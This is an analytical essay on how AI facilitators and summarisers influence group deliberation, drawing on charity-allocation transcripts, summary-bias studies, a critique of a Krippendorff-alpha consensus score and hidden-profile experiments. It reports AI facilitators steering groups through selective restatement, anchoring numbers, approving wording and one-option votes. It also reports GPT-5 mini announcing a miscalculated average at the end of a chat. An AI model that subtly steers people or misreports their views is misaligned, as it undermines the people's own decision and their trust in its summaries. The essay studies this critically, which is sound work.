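If facilitators steer groups, they must do it through the messages they post. The summarization facilitator was instructed not to suggest numbers or take sides, but it still had to choose which views to repeat, how to word them and what to ask next. Parisi and colleagues published seven transcripts, including five from discussions with a facilitator, which show what the facilitators did but not what each group would have decided without them. Research on people who read AI summaries on their own provides some better-controlled evidence.

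### Choosing which views to repeat

In one transcript, three participants called Bear, Badger and Dolphin divided money among an ocean charity, a rainforest charity and homes for orphans. Bear first proposed 50% for the oceans, and Badger proposed 45% for the orphans. Dolphin proposed 40% for the rainforest, but was "a little undecided" and thought all three causes were important. The summarization facilitator then listed three proposals, each "prioritizing" a different charity, which made Dolphin's view sound firmer than it was.

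Bear later mentioned experience at university with rainforest charities that "were not very good". The next recap listed the "effectiveness or track record of different charities" among the things the group was weighing, which turned Bear's remark about other charities into a general consideration. Charity Navigator had scored the rainforest charity under discussion 100%. Dolphin then said that this charity seemed to focus on campaigning. Bear proposed 45% for the oceans, 30% for the orphans and 25% for the rainforest, and Dolphin agreed just before time ran out.

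The members' opening splits had given the rainforest about 32% on average, so the proposal cut its share by seven percentage points. The facilitator followed its instructions throughout. But Dolphin was probably responding to Bear rather than to the recap, and Bear also made a good case for the oceans. The group might have reached the same result without a facilitator.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested what 18 language models leave out when they summarise many opinions. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions, in a dataset called DeliberationBank. The models summarised between 10 and 300 opinions at a time. To score the summaries, the researchers trained a smaller model on 3,600 sets of human judgments and tested it on another 900. Given one person's opinion and a summary, this model predicts how well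 the summary represents that opinion, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The researchers used software to find the opinions that were least like others with the same stance or topic. All 18 models represented these unusual opinions less well than the rest, by 0.036 on average. When the researchers picked the same proportion of opinions at random, the gap was only 0.001. They also asked 1,000 people on each of two questions whether their opinion differed from most Americans'. The summaries were also worse at representing people who said yes, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI had changed their lives. The two methods mostly identified different people, which makes the pattern more convincing.

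A gap of 0.036 is small, about half the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models. A proportionate summary gives less space to a view that few people hold, so the gap isn't necessarily unfair. The scores also come from the trained judge, whose ratings correlated with people's at only about 0.5, and the gap may arise because the judge is worse at recognising an unusual opinion in a summary.

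The same researchers tested whether models favour opinions that come early or late in the input. Their introduction lists order bias as a finding, but their test found no consistent pattern. The test covered only two models, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-30B, summarising 500 or 1,000 comments, so speaking first may still matter in a five-minute chat.

A summary may give extra weight to opinions that resemble one another. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that Amazon's AI summaries overrepresent fake reviews because the summaries look for common themes, and fake reviews tend to use similar language. *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews*, another version of the paper, also reports that sellers who manipulated their reviews improved their sales rank more than competitors did after the summaries appeared. The evidence is observational and relies on indirect signs that a product has fake reviews. If the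 explanation is right, an organised campaign could influence the summary of a public consultation by submitting many similar comments.

The problem is different in a group of three, where the facilitator has room to mention everyone's view. An unusual proposal is less likely to be left out and may get more attention than it would have otherwise.

### Turning an extreme proposal into an anchor

An anchor is a number that, once mentioned, pulls later judgments towards it. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the classic demonstration. Researchers spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it showed, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw the number 10, and 45 among those who saw 65. The estimates differed by 20 points,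 about 36% of the 55-point gap between the anchors. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

Parisi and colleagues suspect that something similar happened in the charity study. They suggest that facilitators, by restating members' splits, turned outlying splits into anchors or made them seem more legitimate. One of their examples is a discussion from Study 1 in which Gemini helped a group divide money between two animal charities and homes for orphans.

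Bear began with 40% for each animal charity and 20% for the orphans. Badger also favoured animals but gave no numbers. Alligator had chosen 50% for each animal charity and nothing for the orphans, but added "I can definitely change". Gemini restated both splits and asked whether there was any room for the orphans or whether the group was "firm" on animals. Bear then offered to raise both animal charities to 50%. Gemini formally proposed 50/50/0 only after Bear's offer, and all three members accepted it.

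Bear's offer came nine seconds after Gemini's recap and 17 seconds after Alligator's message. The recap was about 100 words long, which takes most people around 25 seconds to read, and Bear also had to type the offer, so Bear was probably responding to Alligator. The extreme proposal may well have influenced Bear's offer, but it would have been on the screen without a facilitator too.

In another transcript, an extreme proposal had no such effect. Elephant wanted 70% for homes for orphans, Gorilla proposed 40/30/30, and Tiger sided with Gorilla. Before Claude had recapped anything, Elephant asked whether they were settling on 40%. Claude then mentioned the 70% as Elephant's earlier suggestion, but the group still settled on 40%.

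A member's proposal also differs from a number on a wheel because the others learn from it what that member wants, and moving towards it may be an ordinary compromise. The example split in Gemini's welcome message, "30%/40%/30%", was closer to a number on the wheel because it appeared before anyone had stated a preference.

### Turning vague preferences into exact numbers

Badger never proposed a percentage but had endorsed an exact one by the end. When a task requires numbers, someone has to turn vague preferences into them. But a preference for animals fits both 40/40/20 and 50/50/0, so whoever first puts a number on it has some influence over the result.

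Another discussion was about the rainforest charity, children in remote villages and humanitarian aid in Sudan. GPT-5 mini offered three ready-made numerical splits six seconds after the first greeting.

| | A: "equal" | B: "urgent need" | C: "prevention & long-term" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainforest | 33% | 20% | 40% |
| Children | 33% | 30% | 40% |
| Sudan | 34% | 50% | 20% |

Every option gave the rainforest at least 20%, although Butterfly turned out to want nothing for it and Swan wanted exactly 20%. The labels also included reasons, such as "urgent need" as an argument for Sudan. Members could propose a different split, but that took more effort than naming a letter.

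Llama chose option B without giving a reason. Llama later typed 50/25/25, which more than doubled the rainforest's share, and 30 seconds after that accepted an average that gave the rainforest 23%. Llama probably didn't have an exact preference, but GPT-5 mini's calculations treated each of these answers as an exact preference.

### Asking everyone to accept one option

Once a facilitator puts a single option to the group, members can end the discussion by saying yes. Gemini proposed 50/50/0 and invited members to argue for a "smaller symbolic percentage" for the orphans, which left out the 20% Bear had started with. After two members accepted, Gemini said it needed only Alligator's confirmation. Alligator had suggested the split, so this put no pressure on anyone who disagreed, but in another group it easily could have. Gemini declared a consensus less than three minutes into the discussion,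 and the members didn't reopen the question in the remaining two minutes.

GPT-5 mini instead averaged the members' splits and asked each of them to reply "accept" or send new numbers. This looks neutral, but it penalises people who accept. Suppose the three members give a charity a, b and c, so the first average is

m₁ = (a + b + c) / 3.

If the first member accepts, the facilitator replaces a with m₁. If the other two don't move, the next average is

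m₂ = (m₁ + b + c) / 3.

The first member's original number now has a weight of one ninth instead of one third. If this member keeps agreeing, the average approaches (b + c) / 2, which leaves out their original view.

This began to happen to Llama. Llama was at 50% for the rainforest, Swan at 20% and Butterfly at 0%, so the average was 23%. After Llama accepted that average, the correct next one was 14%, and further rounds would have brought it close to 10%. Swan and Butterfly could therefore lower the rainforest's share just by not accepting the average, without persuading Llama.

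The principles facilitator also asked groups to confirm that they agreed, which was the strategy it selected most often (525 times in Study 2). A question like "Does everyone agree?" can draw out an unspoken objection or make objecting more awkward. The published counts don't show which happened more often.

### Recording a view wrongly

GPT-5 mini also misstated Swan's preference. Swan had asked for 40% for the children, 40% for Sudan and 20% for the rainforest, and GPT-5 mini used those figures correctly in three averages. Swan then wrote "go 40-40-20", followed by "20 for rainforest". After that, GPT-5 mini, whose own lists put the rainforest first, counted Swan as giving the rainforest 40% and Sudan 20%.

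| | Rainforest | Children | Sudan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, who had accepted the last average | 23% | 32% | 45% |
| Butterfly | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| Swan, as GPT-5 mini counted | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Swan, as stated | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Average that GPT-5 mini announced | 21% | 34% | 45% |
| Correct average | 14% | 34% | 52% |

The error moved seven percentage points from Sudan to the rainforest. The chat closed four seconds after GPT-5 mini posted the result, so nobody could correct it there. It was the last number the members saw before making their final allocations, though they could ignore it.

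People make similar mistakes. In a group without a facilitator, Bear wanted to divide everything equally between two charities, and Lion thought this meant 25% each. Bear corrected Lion within half a minute, with plenty of time left. GPT-5 mini's error was harder to catch because it came at the end and looked carefully calculated. A newer model would probably make fewer such errors. A facilitator could also prevent them by naming the charity with every percentage and leaving time for corrections.

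### Changing the tone

A summary can report every number correctly and still favour one option through its wording. When Claude recapped the discussion about orphans, it called Gorilla's 40/30/30 split "more balanced" than Elephant's 70%. The split is more even, but "balanced" also sounds like approval, and Elephant would have had to argue against balance to defend the original 70% proposal.

A stronger example is in the summarization prompt, which gives the model sample messages to imitate. One of them reads "it seems like everyone wants to help people over planet". If the model imitated that message too closely in a group split between a humanitarian charity and an environmental one, its summary would favor the humanitarian charity. This can't explain why the women's charity lost money, because that charity also helps people.

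In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) measured how often summaries change the tone of the original. Four language models summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews and 1,000 news interviews, and GPT-4o-mini classified each original and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's classification differed from the original's in about 22% of cases. For example, one reviewer was returning a tablet but enjoyed it most of the time and called it "fun" and "useful". The summary kept little of this praise, and the classification changed from neutral to negative.

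Complete reversals were rare. No model turned more than 2.2% of reviews from negative to positive, or more than 1.8% from positive to negative. Most changes were to or from neutral, where the classifier could easily label two similar texts differently. The models were also small or old. Phi-3-mini changed the classification of 34.5% of reviews, compared with about 15% for each of the other three.

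Telling Llama 3 8B to be an unbiased summariser and not to alter the sentiment of the text didn't help much. Its rate of tone changes rose from 14.5% to 15.2% on reviews and fell from 21.9% to 21.0% on interviews. An instruction to be neutral in a facilitator's prompt is therefore weak evidence that its summaries will be neutral.

### Do readers then choose differently?

The published version of that study, Alessa and colleagues' *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), adds an experiment with human readers. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. They said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading an original review. This is a difference of 32 percentage points, or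 a relative increase of about 62%, though the researchers describe it as a 32% increase.

The researchers chose examples in which the summary had changed the tone drastically, such as from negative to positive. The experiment shows that a badly distorted summary can change people's stated choices, but not how much a typical summary changes them. Nobody spent any money, and the people who read the summaries could not check them against the original reviews.

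Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, ran an experiment that is closer to a group chat because everyone saw both the summary and the reviews. They showed 278 people descriptions of four products, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants then saw an AI summary and customer reviews, one after the other, in random order. The researchers created contrasting versions of the summaries by reversing the tone of real Amazon ones. After each step, participants rated the product and said how likely they were to buy it for a friend.

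People anchored on whichever they saw first, the summary or the reviews. Reviews could still change an opinion formed from a summary, but summaries could not change one formed from reviews. Negative summaries had more influence than positive ones. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even though the summaries sometimes affected their judgments more, so asking people whether a summary influenced them may not reveal much.

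If this pattern carries over to group discussions, a live recap should have less influence than an opening message, because members have already read what it summarises. GPT-5 mini's three ready-made options would then be a bigger concern than a recap. A recap would have more influence on someone who joins the meeting late and reads nothing else. But shoppers don't have to reach agreement with anyone, and a recap could also affect a group by changing what its members think the others will accept.

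Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Govers and colleagues in which AI summaries of social media discussions led readers to see polarised threads as balanced. Showing readers what percentage of commenters agreed also made them conform more to the majority.

### Do restated outliers explain the women's charity's losses?

Parisi and colleagues base their explanation on their reading of the transcripts and on lists of the words that facilitators used most. These included "split", "proposed", "20 split" and "allocate 50" in discussions of the women's charity, and "split", "50", "25" and "allocate 20" in discussions of the International Fund for Animal Welfare. The lists show that facilitators talked about percentages, which is hard to avoid when helping people divide a budget, but not whether those percentages were outliers or whether members moved towards them.

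The two lists are also very similar, although the women's charity lost money with facilitators and the animal charity gained it. Repeating outliers can raise or lower a charity's share, depending on whether the outliers are high or low. This would explain the loss for the women's charity only if facilitators repeated low proposals more often or more prominently than high ones. Restating all three members' proposals equally would have no net effect, because the proposals' differences from the group's average always add up to zero.

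The imbalance would have to be large to produce a shift of 5.5 points. If restating a proposal moved groups 36% of the way toward it, as the wheel of fortune did with estimates, facilitators would have to restate proposals that were on average 15 points below the group's opening average for women. If the effect was weaker, the proposals would have to be even lower.

The only published transcript with both a facilitator and the women's charity doesn't fit this explanation. The members first proposed shares of 60%, 45% and 40% for women. The principles facilitator repeated none of these numbers, but it did repeat Bear's suggestion to split "equally but" prioritise women and the forest, calling it "an interesting principle". A literally equal split would have lowered the women's share, but the other two members responded that women should be the top priority.

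This explanation also gives no reason to expect the same charity to lose with both facilitators. The summarization facilitator's main job was to recap views, while the principles facilitator mostly asked for reasons, reactions and confirmation. If restated outliers caused the loss, the loss should have been larger with the summarization facilitator, but its estimated effect was, if anything, smaller.

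Both facilitators may have encouraged compromise and so pulled groups towards an even split, but this probably doesn't fully explain the women's charity's smaller share. That share was about 37% without a facilitator and 33% or less with one. Compromise could lower it that far only if groups split the money almost evenly, and the charity for children in remote villages averaged about 44% across Study 2. Both facilitators also used Gemini, which may have described the women's charity less favourably than the others. Researchers could check this by removing the charities' names from the facilitators' messages and having people rate the tone.

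### An experiment that randomises the restatement

Parisi and colleagues could test part of their explanation with data they already have, by recording which proposals the facilitator restated in the roughly 150 facilitated discussions of the women's charity. If those proposals weren't lower than the members' average, the explanation would fail. If they were lower, the facilitator might still have been following the conversation rather than leading it, because people probably talk more about proposals that are already gaining support.

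An experiment could avoid this problem by choosing the restated proposal at random. Members would post their splits, and the software would insert one of the three into a fixed sentence, such as "One suggestion so far is 60% for women, 20% for the oceans and 20% for the rainforest." Other groups would get a message of the same length without any numbers, and the facilitator would send no other messages to either set of groups.

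For each charity, let O be the average of the members' opening shares, R the share in the restated proposal and F the final average. The researchers would then estimate k in

F − O = k(R − O) + other influences.

If k is 0, restating a proposal has no effect, and if k is 1, the group moves all the way to it. The group that opened with 60%, 45% and 40% for women had an average of about 48%. With k at 0.36, restating the 60% would raise the final share by about four points, and restating the 40% would lower it by three. Because the software picks the proposal at random, a group's existing leanings can't explain a difference between those two outcomes.

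A few hundred discussions should be enough for this. Suppose that other influences typically move a group's average by 10 points in either direction, and that restated proposals are typically 12 points from the average. A study with 225 discussions, the number Study 2 had in each condition, would then have an 80% chance of detecting a k of about 0.16.

The researchers could test whether the number itself acts as an anchor by giving other groups a random example before anyone speaks, as Gemini did with its 30/40/30. If the random example shifted groups' choices as much as a restated proposal did, anchoring would be the likely cause. If only members' own proposals had an effect, groups would more likely be responding to what their members wanted. Another condition could restate all three proposals side by side, which is the simplest remedy for a facilitator that gives one of them too much weight.

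## What does a numerical consensus score measure?

The charity study's main outcome was the change in a group's consensus score. Parisi and colleagues based this score on a rescaled version of Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that compares the disagreement between people with the disagreement expected by chance.

Klaus Krippendorff's statistic comes from content analysis, in which several people (coders) label the same material, such as news articles, and researchers want to know whether they can trust the labels. In the charity study, the members correspond to the coders, the charities to the articles, and the percentages to the labels.

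### How to calculate the score

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines alpha as

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Parisi and colleagues use the version for interval data, meaning numbers for which a gap of 10 is the same size anywhere on the scale. This version squares each gap, so a gap of 20 points counts four times as much as a gap of 10.

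With three members and three charities, Dₒ is the average squared gap between two members' percentages for the same charity. Dₑ is the average squared gap between any two of the group's nine percentages, regardless of member or charity. Alpha is 1 if members agree perfectly, 0 if they agree only as much as they would if someone had shuffled the nine percentages, and negative if they agree less than that.

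One example is the group that divided money between two animal charities and homes for orphans. Badger never gave numbers, so this example assumes that Badger's opening split was the same as Bear's. The calculations here apply the published definitions and are not results from the paper.

| | WildAid | IFAW | Homes for orphans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Alligator | 50 | 50 | 0 |
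| Badger (assumed) | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Squared gap, Bear and Alligator | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Squared gap, Bear and Badger | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared gap, Alligator and Badger | 100 | 100 | 400 |

The nine squared gaps add up to 1,200, so Dₒ is 1,200 / 9, or about 133. The nine percentages form 36 pairs, whose squared gaps add up to 19,800, so Dₑ is 19,800 / 36 = 550. Alpha is therefore 1 − 133/550, or about 0.76.

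Parisi and colleagues then convert alpha to the consensus score:

score = (300α + 100) / 4.

This group's score would be about 82. They also set any score below 0 to 0 and any score above 100 to 100.

The constants look arbitrary, but for three members and three charities the formula simplifies. Let W be the sum of the squared gaps between each member's percentage and the group's average for that charity. Let B be three times the sum of the squared gaps between those averages and an equal third. Then Dₒ = W/3 and Dₑ = (B + W)/4, and the formula becomes

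score = 100 × B / (B + W).

In the example, B is 1,800 and W is 400, which again gives 82. W increases as members differ more from one another, and B increases as the group's average split becomes more lopsided, so the score measures disagreement relative to how lopsided the split is. The lowest alpha that three complete allocations can produce is −1/3, which converts to a score of exactly 0, so the clamp only corrects rounding errors.

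An alpha of 0 converts to a score of 25, which is the baseline for shuffling all nine of a group's numbers together. Unrelated people would score slightly differently, because each member's three percentages must add up to 100. Shuffling each member's three numbers separately keeps that total and gives an average score of 33. Groups in Study 2 averaged about 51 before they talked, so they already agreed more than that.

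A consensus score of 75 has no special meaning here, although it corresponds to an alpha of 0.667. *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020) describes a common rule of thumb that researchers need at least that alpha to draw conclusions from coded data. But the rule is for coders who work separately and are supposed to find the same thing. The members of these groups had talked to one another and had a reason to agree, and people who want to support different charities haven't made an error.

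### Different decisions can have the same score

In the example, the group's score would have risen from 82 to 100 if all three members' final submissions had been 50/50/0, or if Alligator had accepted 40/40/20. The orphans would have got nothing in the first case and 20% in the second. A researcher with only the scores would record the same 18-point improvement in both cases.

If a facilitator shifted groups from 40/40/20 to 50/50/0, its measured effect on consensus would be zero. More data wouldn't change that, because the groups would agree equally well either way.

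Groups with the same amount of disagreement can also get different scores, because the score depends partly on the group's average split. Suppose two members choose 40/30/30 and the third chooses 35/35/30. Their score is 78. If two members choose 80/10/10 and the third chooses 75/15/10, their score is over 99. In both groups, the third member moves five points from the first charity to the second, which is the same amount of money. The second group scores higher only because its split is more lopsided.

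A facilitator that encourages compromise could therefore lower a group's score by moving it towards an equal split, even if the members end up no further apart. One that pushes a group towards an extreme split could raise the score without bringing the members closer together. These effects disappear if the members agree perfectly, as they did in at least half of the unfacilitated discussions in Study 2. But a quarter of those discussions ended with a score of about 72 or less. The published figures don't show how many of these groups seriously disagreed and how many differed by a few points over a nearly equal split.

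### Why a nearly equal split can score zero

This problem is most extreme when three people agree to divide the money equally. Since 100 isn't divisible by three, members using whole percentages have to give one charity an extra point, as GPT-5 mini did in its "equal" option. If each member gives the extra point to a different charity, their splits are 33/33/34, 34/33/33 and 33/34/33. Dₒ is then 2/3 and Dₑ is 1/2, so alpha is −1/3 and the score is 0.

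Three members who each give everything to a different charity also score 0. Their disagreements are 100 times as large, but so are the gaps between the percentages overall, and alpha depends only on the ratio of the two. In both groups the average split is equal across the charities, so B is 0.

The score is 33 if two of the three members who wanted an equal split give the extra point to the same charity, and 100 if all three do. The score can therefore go from its minimum to its maximum depending on where people put a single percentage point. Sliders that moved in steps of five would not prevent this, because 35/35/30, 30/35/35 and 35/30/35 also score 0. Since the score determined each group's weight in the payout, a group that scored 0 this way would have had no influence over the donation, despite agreeing almost completely.

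If all three members could choose exactly one third for each charity, alpha would be undefined, because Dₒ and Dₑ would both be 0. Parisi and colleagues give no rule for this case, and clamping can't help without a number to clamp. According to RCampus' *IRR Krippendorff's Alpha Data Quality Warnings*, a help page for grading software, the program returns a value when all scores are identical, but that value isn't meaningful. A score of 100 would make sense for three people who agree on equal shares. The missing rule may never have mattered, because whole-number sliders would have made exact thirds impossible. The 33/33/34 problem is more likely to have affected real groups.

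Researchers who use alpha for its original purpose know about a similar problem. *5.1 Inter-Coder Agreement*, an online methods guide, gives an example in which two coders agree on three of four cases but get an alpha of 0 because one of them never used one of the categories. This result makes some sense for coding, because if nearly every article gets the same label, coders can agree most of the time without paying attention to the articles. Their agreement is then weak evidence that the labels are reliable. But an equal split among charities is a real decision, and three people who nearly agree on it have nearly reached consensus.

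Alpha can also be unstable because it is calculated from so few numbers. *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* (2022) reanalyses one of Krippendorff's examples, in which four coders label 12 items. Removing a single item, on which all four coders disagreed, raises alpha from 0.743 to 0.857. The 95% confidence interval for alpha with all 12 items is 0.459 to 1. Each group in the charity study has only three items. Averaging over hundreds of groups reduces much of the resulting noise, but the rest still makes a small effect of facilitation harder to detect.

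### Other measures of agreement

Parisi and colleagues also report several other measures as robustness checks. One is the Euclidean distance between members' splits, which is straight-line distance extended to three percentages. Bear and Alligator differ by 10, 10 and 20 points, so the distance between them is √(100 + 100 + 400), or about 24.5. The others include the standard deviation of the members' allocations, which measures how spread out they are, and how far each member moved towards the group's average.

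The paper describes these measures only in words, so the table below uses a simple version of each. The distance between members is the average over the three pairs, the standard deviation is the average over the three charities, and the last column is a member's average distance from the group's average split.

| Three members' splits | Consensus score | Distance between members | Standard deviation | Distance from group average |
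|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40/40/20 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 50/50/0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40/40/20, 50/50/0, 40/40/20 | 82 | 16.3 | 6.3 | 10.9 |
| 33/33/34, 34/33/33, 33/34/33 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 100/0/0, 0/100/0, 0/0/100 | 0 | 141.4 | 47.1 | 81.6 |
| All exactly one third each | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of these measures, the distance between members best shows how far apart people are. It is very small for the group that nearly agreed on equal shares and very large for the group that agreed on nothing. The standard deviation is more useful for measuring how much members differ on a typical charity, and researchers can also calculate it for a single charity. The consensus score is suited to measuring whether members favour the same charities strongly enough to outweigh their differences. None of these measures can distinguish unanimity on 40/40/20 from unanimity on 50/50/0.

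Movement towards the group's average shows who gave way, but the result depends on whether the researchers use the opening or the final average, and the paper doesn't specify which. Suppose Bear, Badger and Alligator open as in the worked example and all finish at 50/50/0. Bear starts 8.2 points from the opening average and finishes 16.3 points from it, so by that measure Bear has moved away from the group. But Bear has also moved 24.5 points closer to the final average, and that result makes more sense for a group that has just become unanimous.

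Parisi and colleagues also report how much each person changed, regardless of direction. If this is the distance between a member's opening and final splits, it could reveal movement that doesn't affect the consensus score. For example, three members who all went from 40/40/20 to 50/50/0 would each have moved 24.5 points while their score stayed at 100. But the paper describes the measure as a difference in the change in alpha, which is hard to interpret for a single person. Either way, a measure that ignores direction can't show which charity gained, so researchers have to compare the average allocations to find out.

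Alpha also depends on the choice to treat the ratings as interval data. For the same table of ratings, Krippendorff gets an alpha of 0.743 if the ratings are only names for categories, 0.849 if they are interval data and 0.797 if they are ratio data. The ratio version measures each gap relative to the size of the two numbers, so it treats 10% and 0% as completely different but 50% and 40% as quite close. That might suit a charity that cares most about getting something rather than nothing. The interval version suits a budget better, because ten percentage points are worth the same number of dollars whether a share rises from 0% to 10% or from 40% to 50%.

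The study's other measures give little sign that the consensus score missed a large effect. In Study 2, the distance between members fell by 16.0 points without a facilitator, 17.6 with the summarization facilitator and 15.8 with the principles facilitator, each with a standard error of about 1.1. The summarization facilitator did slightly better on every measure, but all the measures use the same allocations, so they aren't independent evidence.

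The robustness checks also differ from the main results in ways that are not explained. In the robustness checks, the change in alpha, "normalized between 0 and 100", averages about 7 to 8 points across the conditions of Study 2, while the main results put the average change in the consensus score at 26 to 32 points. A different scale can't fully explain this, because the principles facilitator is slightly ahead of no facilitator in the robustness checks but behind it in the main results. The two sets of figures must differ in some other way, perhaps in the formula or in which discussions they include, which makes the robustness checks less reassuring.

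## Do groups that share more or agree more reason better?

Researchers can't judge whether a group in the charity study reasoned its way to the right split, because two people can know the same facts about the charities and still care about different causes. To test whether a facilitator improves a group's reasoning, researchers need a task whose answer they know but the group doesn't.

Many studies of group decisions use a hidden profile, a task in which members can recognise the best option only by pooling facts that each holds alone. Two recent experiments tried language model facilitators on tasks like this. In one, groups shared more facts but chose no better. In the other, groups chose better, mostly because more groups reached agreement.

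### Three cities and thirty facts

Alsobay and colleagues asked groups of five to choose one of three fictional cities (Eldoron, Myloria or Cragnio) to host an international sporting event. Ten facts described each city. Each member received a brief with 14 or 15 of the 30, and the software stopped them from pasting it into the chat. After a minute of introductions, the groups had ten minutes to talk.

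To define the best city, the researchers gave each favourable fact one point, each unfavourable fact minus one and each neutral fact zero.

| Facts counted | Eldoron | Myloria | Cragnio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue's brief | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Green's brief | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Orange's brief | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Pink's brief | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Red's brief | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Facts that at least two members had | 1 | 4 | 2 |
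| All 30 facts | 6 | 2 | 0 |

The second-to-last row is calculated from the list of who knew what, and the other rows are published scores. Everyone knew that Eldoron was humid, but five of its seven advantages, such as easy public transport, each appeared in only one brief. At least two people knew each of Myloria's advantages, but only one person knew about its traffic and only one about its confusing layout. A group that discussed only what several members knew would therefore prefer Myloria by four points to one. If the members voted before talking, Myloria would win 5–0.

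Each of the 281 groups had either no help, a message reminding members to share what they knew, a sixth participant as facilitator, or GPT-4o as facilitator. Both kinds of facilitator received the same core instructions, to make sure everyone was heard and to keep track of pros and cons, and neither had any facts about the cities. The human facilitators were not professionals. GPT-4o posted about every 90 seconds and whenever someone tagged it.

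### More facts, but no better decisions

| | No facilitator | Reminder | Human | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts mentioned, compared with no facilitator | – | +1.3 | +0.4 | +2.9 |
| Groups in which every member added a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Groups whose own facts favoured Eldoron | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| Groups that chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Groups with GPT-4o mentioned more facts than groups in any other condition. They mentioned 2.9 more facts than groups with no facilitator, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations (Cohen's d = 0.61). They did not send more messages, so each message contained more information on average. Much of the gain probably came from quiet members. GPT-4o addressed someone by name in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators.

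The extra facts did not lead to better decisions. Eldoron won in 23% of the groups with GPT-4o and 31% of those with no facilitator. With about 70 groups per condition, these figures are too uncertain to tell which is higher.

The third row of the table shows how often Eldoron would have won if groups had simply added up the facts they mentioned. It would have won 63% of the time in the GPT-4o groups and 60% of the time in the groups without a facilitator. Even if every group had added up its facts perfectly, GPT-4o would have raised the success rate by only about three points, because the extra facts were spread over three cities and only some of them helped Eldoron. The bigger failure in all four conditions was that groups often had enough facts in the chat to identify Eldoron but chose another city.

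In 254 of the 281 groups, every member reported the same group decision in the exit survey. About 207 groups chose the wrong city, and at most 27 of those gave split reports, so at least 180 groups, nearly two thirds, unanimously reported a wrong choice. However, the survey asked what the group had decided, so a member who privately disagreed would have given the same answer as everyone else.

### Why didn't groups follow their own facts?

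Alsobay and colleagues suggest that members stayed attached to the city that had looked best in their own brief. Their evidence is a statistical model of how each group's choice relates to the facts it mentioned. Leaving out Cragnio's score, which made little difference to this comparison, the model is

log odds of choosing Eldoron over Myloria = 0.395E − 0.734M,

where E and M are the two cities' scores from the facts mentioned. A point for Myloria counts almost twice as much as a point for Eldoron. A group whose facts put Eldoron ahead by 5 to 3 would still be slightly more likely to choose Myloria.

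This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. A group that already liked Myloria may have mentioned more of its advantages, so the preference may have partly caused the score. Alsobay and colleagues call their estimates descriptive and accept that the design can't identify the mechanism.

Repetition could also produce the pattern. Several members could confirm that Myloria had good nightlife, but only one could vouch for Eldoron's public transport. The model treats a fact that one person mentioned once the same as a fact that four people repeated. Earlier research cited by Córdova and colleagues found that people are more persuaded by information that others corroborate. This would favor Myloria even if nobody was attached to it.

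Some facts may have come too late to affect the group's decision. Groups had to stay for the full ten minutes, and GPT-4o was still scheduled to post a minute before the end. A fact someone mentioned in minute nine counts towards the score even if the group had settled on Myloria in minute four.

Eldoron may not have been clearly the best city. The instructions described the differences between the cities as "non-critical", and the scoring gives every favourable fact equal weight, but someone could reasonably think that humidity matters more to athletes than cultural villages do. Alsobay and colleagues asked 119 other people to rate the facts, and most saw them as favourable or unfavourable as intended, but that doesn't show that people weigh them equally. Giving everyone all 30 facts at the start would test this. If most of those groups also chose Myloria, the problem would be the task rather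 than the discussion. Alsobay and colleagues cite a review of 24 earlier studies, which found that groups with full information were much more likely to choose correctly, so the task is probably not the whole explanation.

Anyone can check the explanations based on repetition and timing, because Alsobay and colleagues have released all 14,343 messages.

### A hiring task with better results

In Córdova and colleagues' hiring task, 138 groups of three chose among candidates for a university job. For each candidate, every member saw the same four ratings plus two that nobody else saw. GPT-5 acted as facilitator without seeing the candidates' ratings, either posting to the whole group or messaging each member privately. It could summarise, nudge a quiet member, or play devil's advocate when a group seemed to be agreeing too soon. After new messages arrived, it scored how helpful each of these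 actions would be from 0 to 100, and sent a message only if the highest score was above 70.

All three members chose the best candidate in 32.6% of the groups without a facilitator and in 56.5% of the groups with each kind of facilitator, shared or private. More sharing doesn't fully explain this gain, because only the shared facilitator significantly increased sharing. Groups mentioned an average of 1.7 of the six private facts about the best candidate without a facilitator, 1.9 with the private one, and 2.3 with the shared one.

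A rise in agreement explains more. A group counted as correct only if it was unanimous, and facilitation made unanimity of any kind more likely. The published odds ratios for unanimity imply these counts, out of 46 groups in each condition:

| | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong | Not unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| No facilitator | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| Private facilitator | 26 | 11 | 9 |
| Shared facilitator | 26 | 12 | 8 |

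Among the unanimous groups, 65% were right without a facilitator, 70% with the private one and 68% with the shared one. Unanimous groups were much more common with a facilitator, and about as likely to be right. About three quarters of the additional unanimous groups were right, far more than if the facilitator had pushed people to agree on a random candidate. But in many of the split groups, two members may already have preferred the best candidate, and facilitation may only have persuaded the third. If so, the benefit would be much smaller under majority rule, which Alsobay and colleagues used to score the cities. A table of the individual votes would show whether this was the case.

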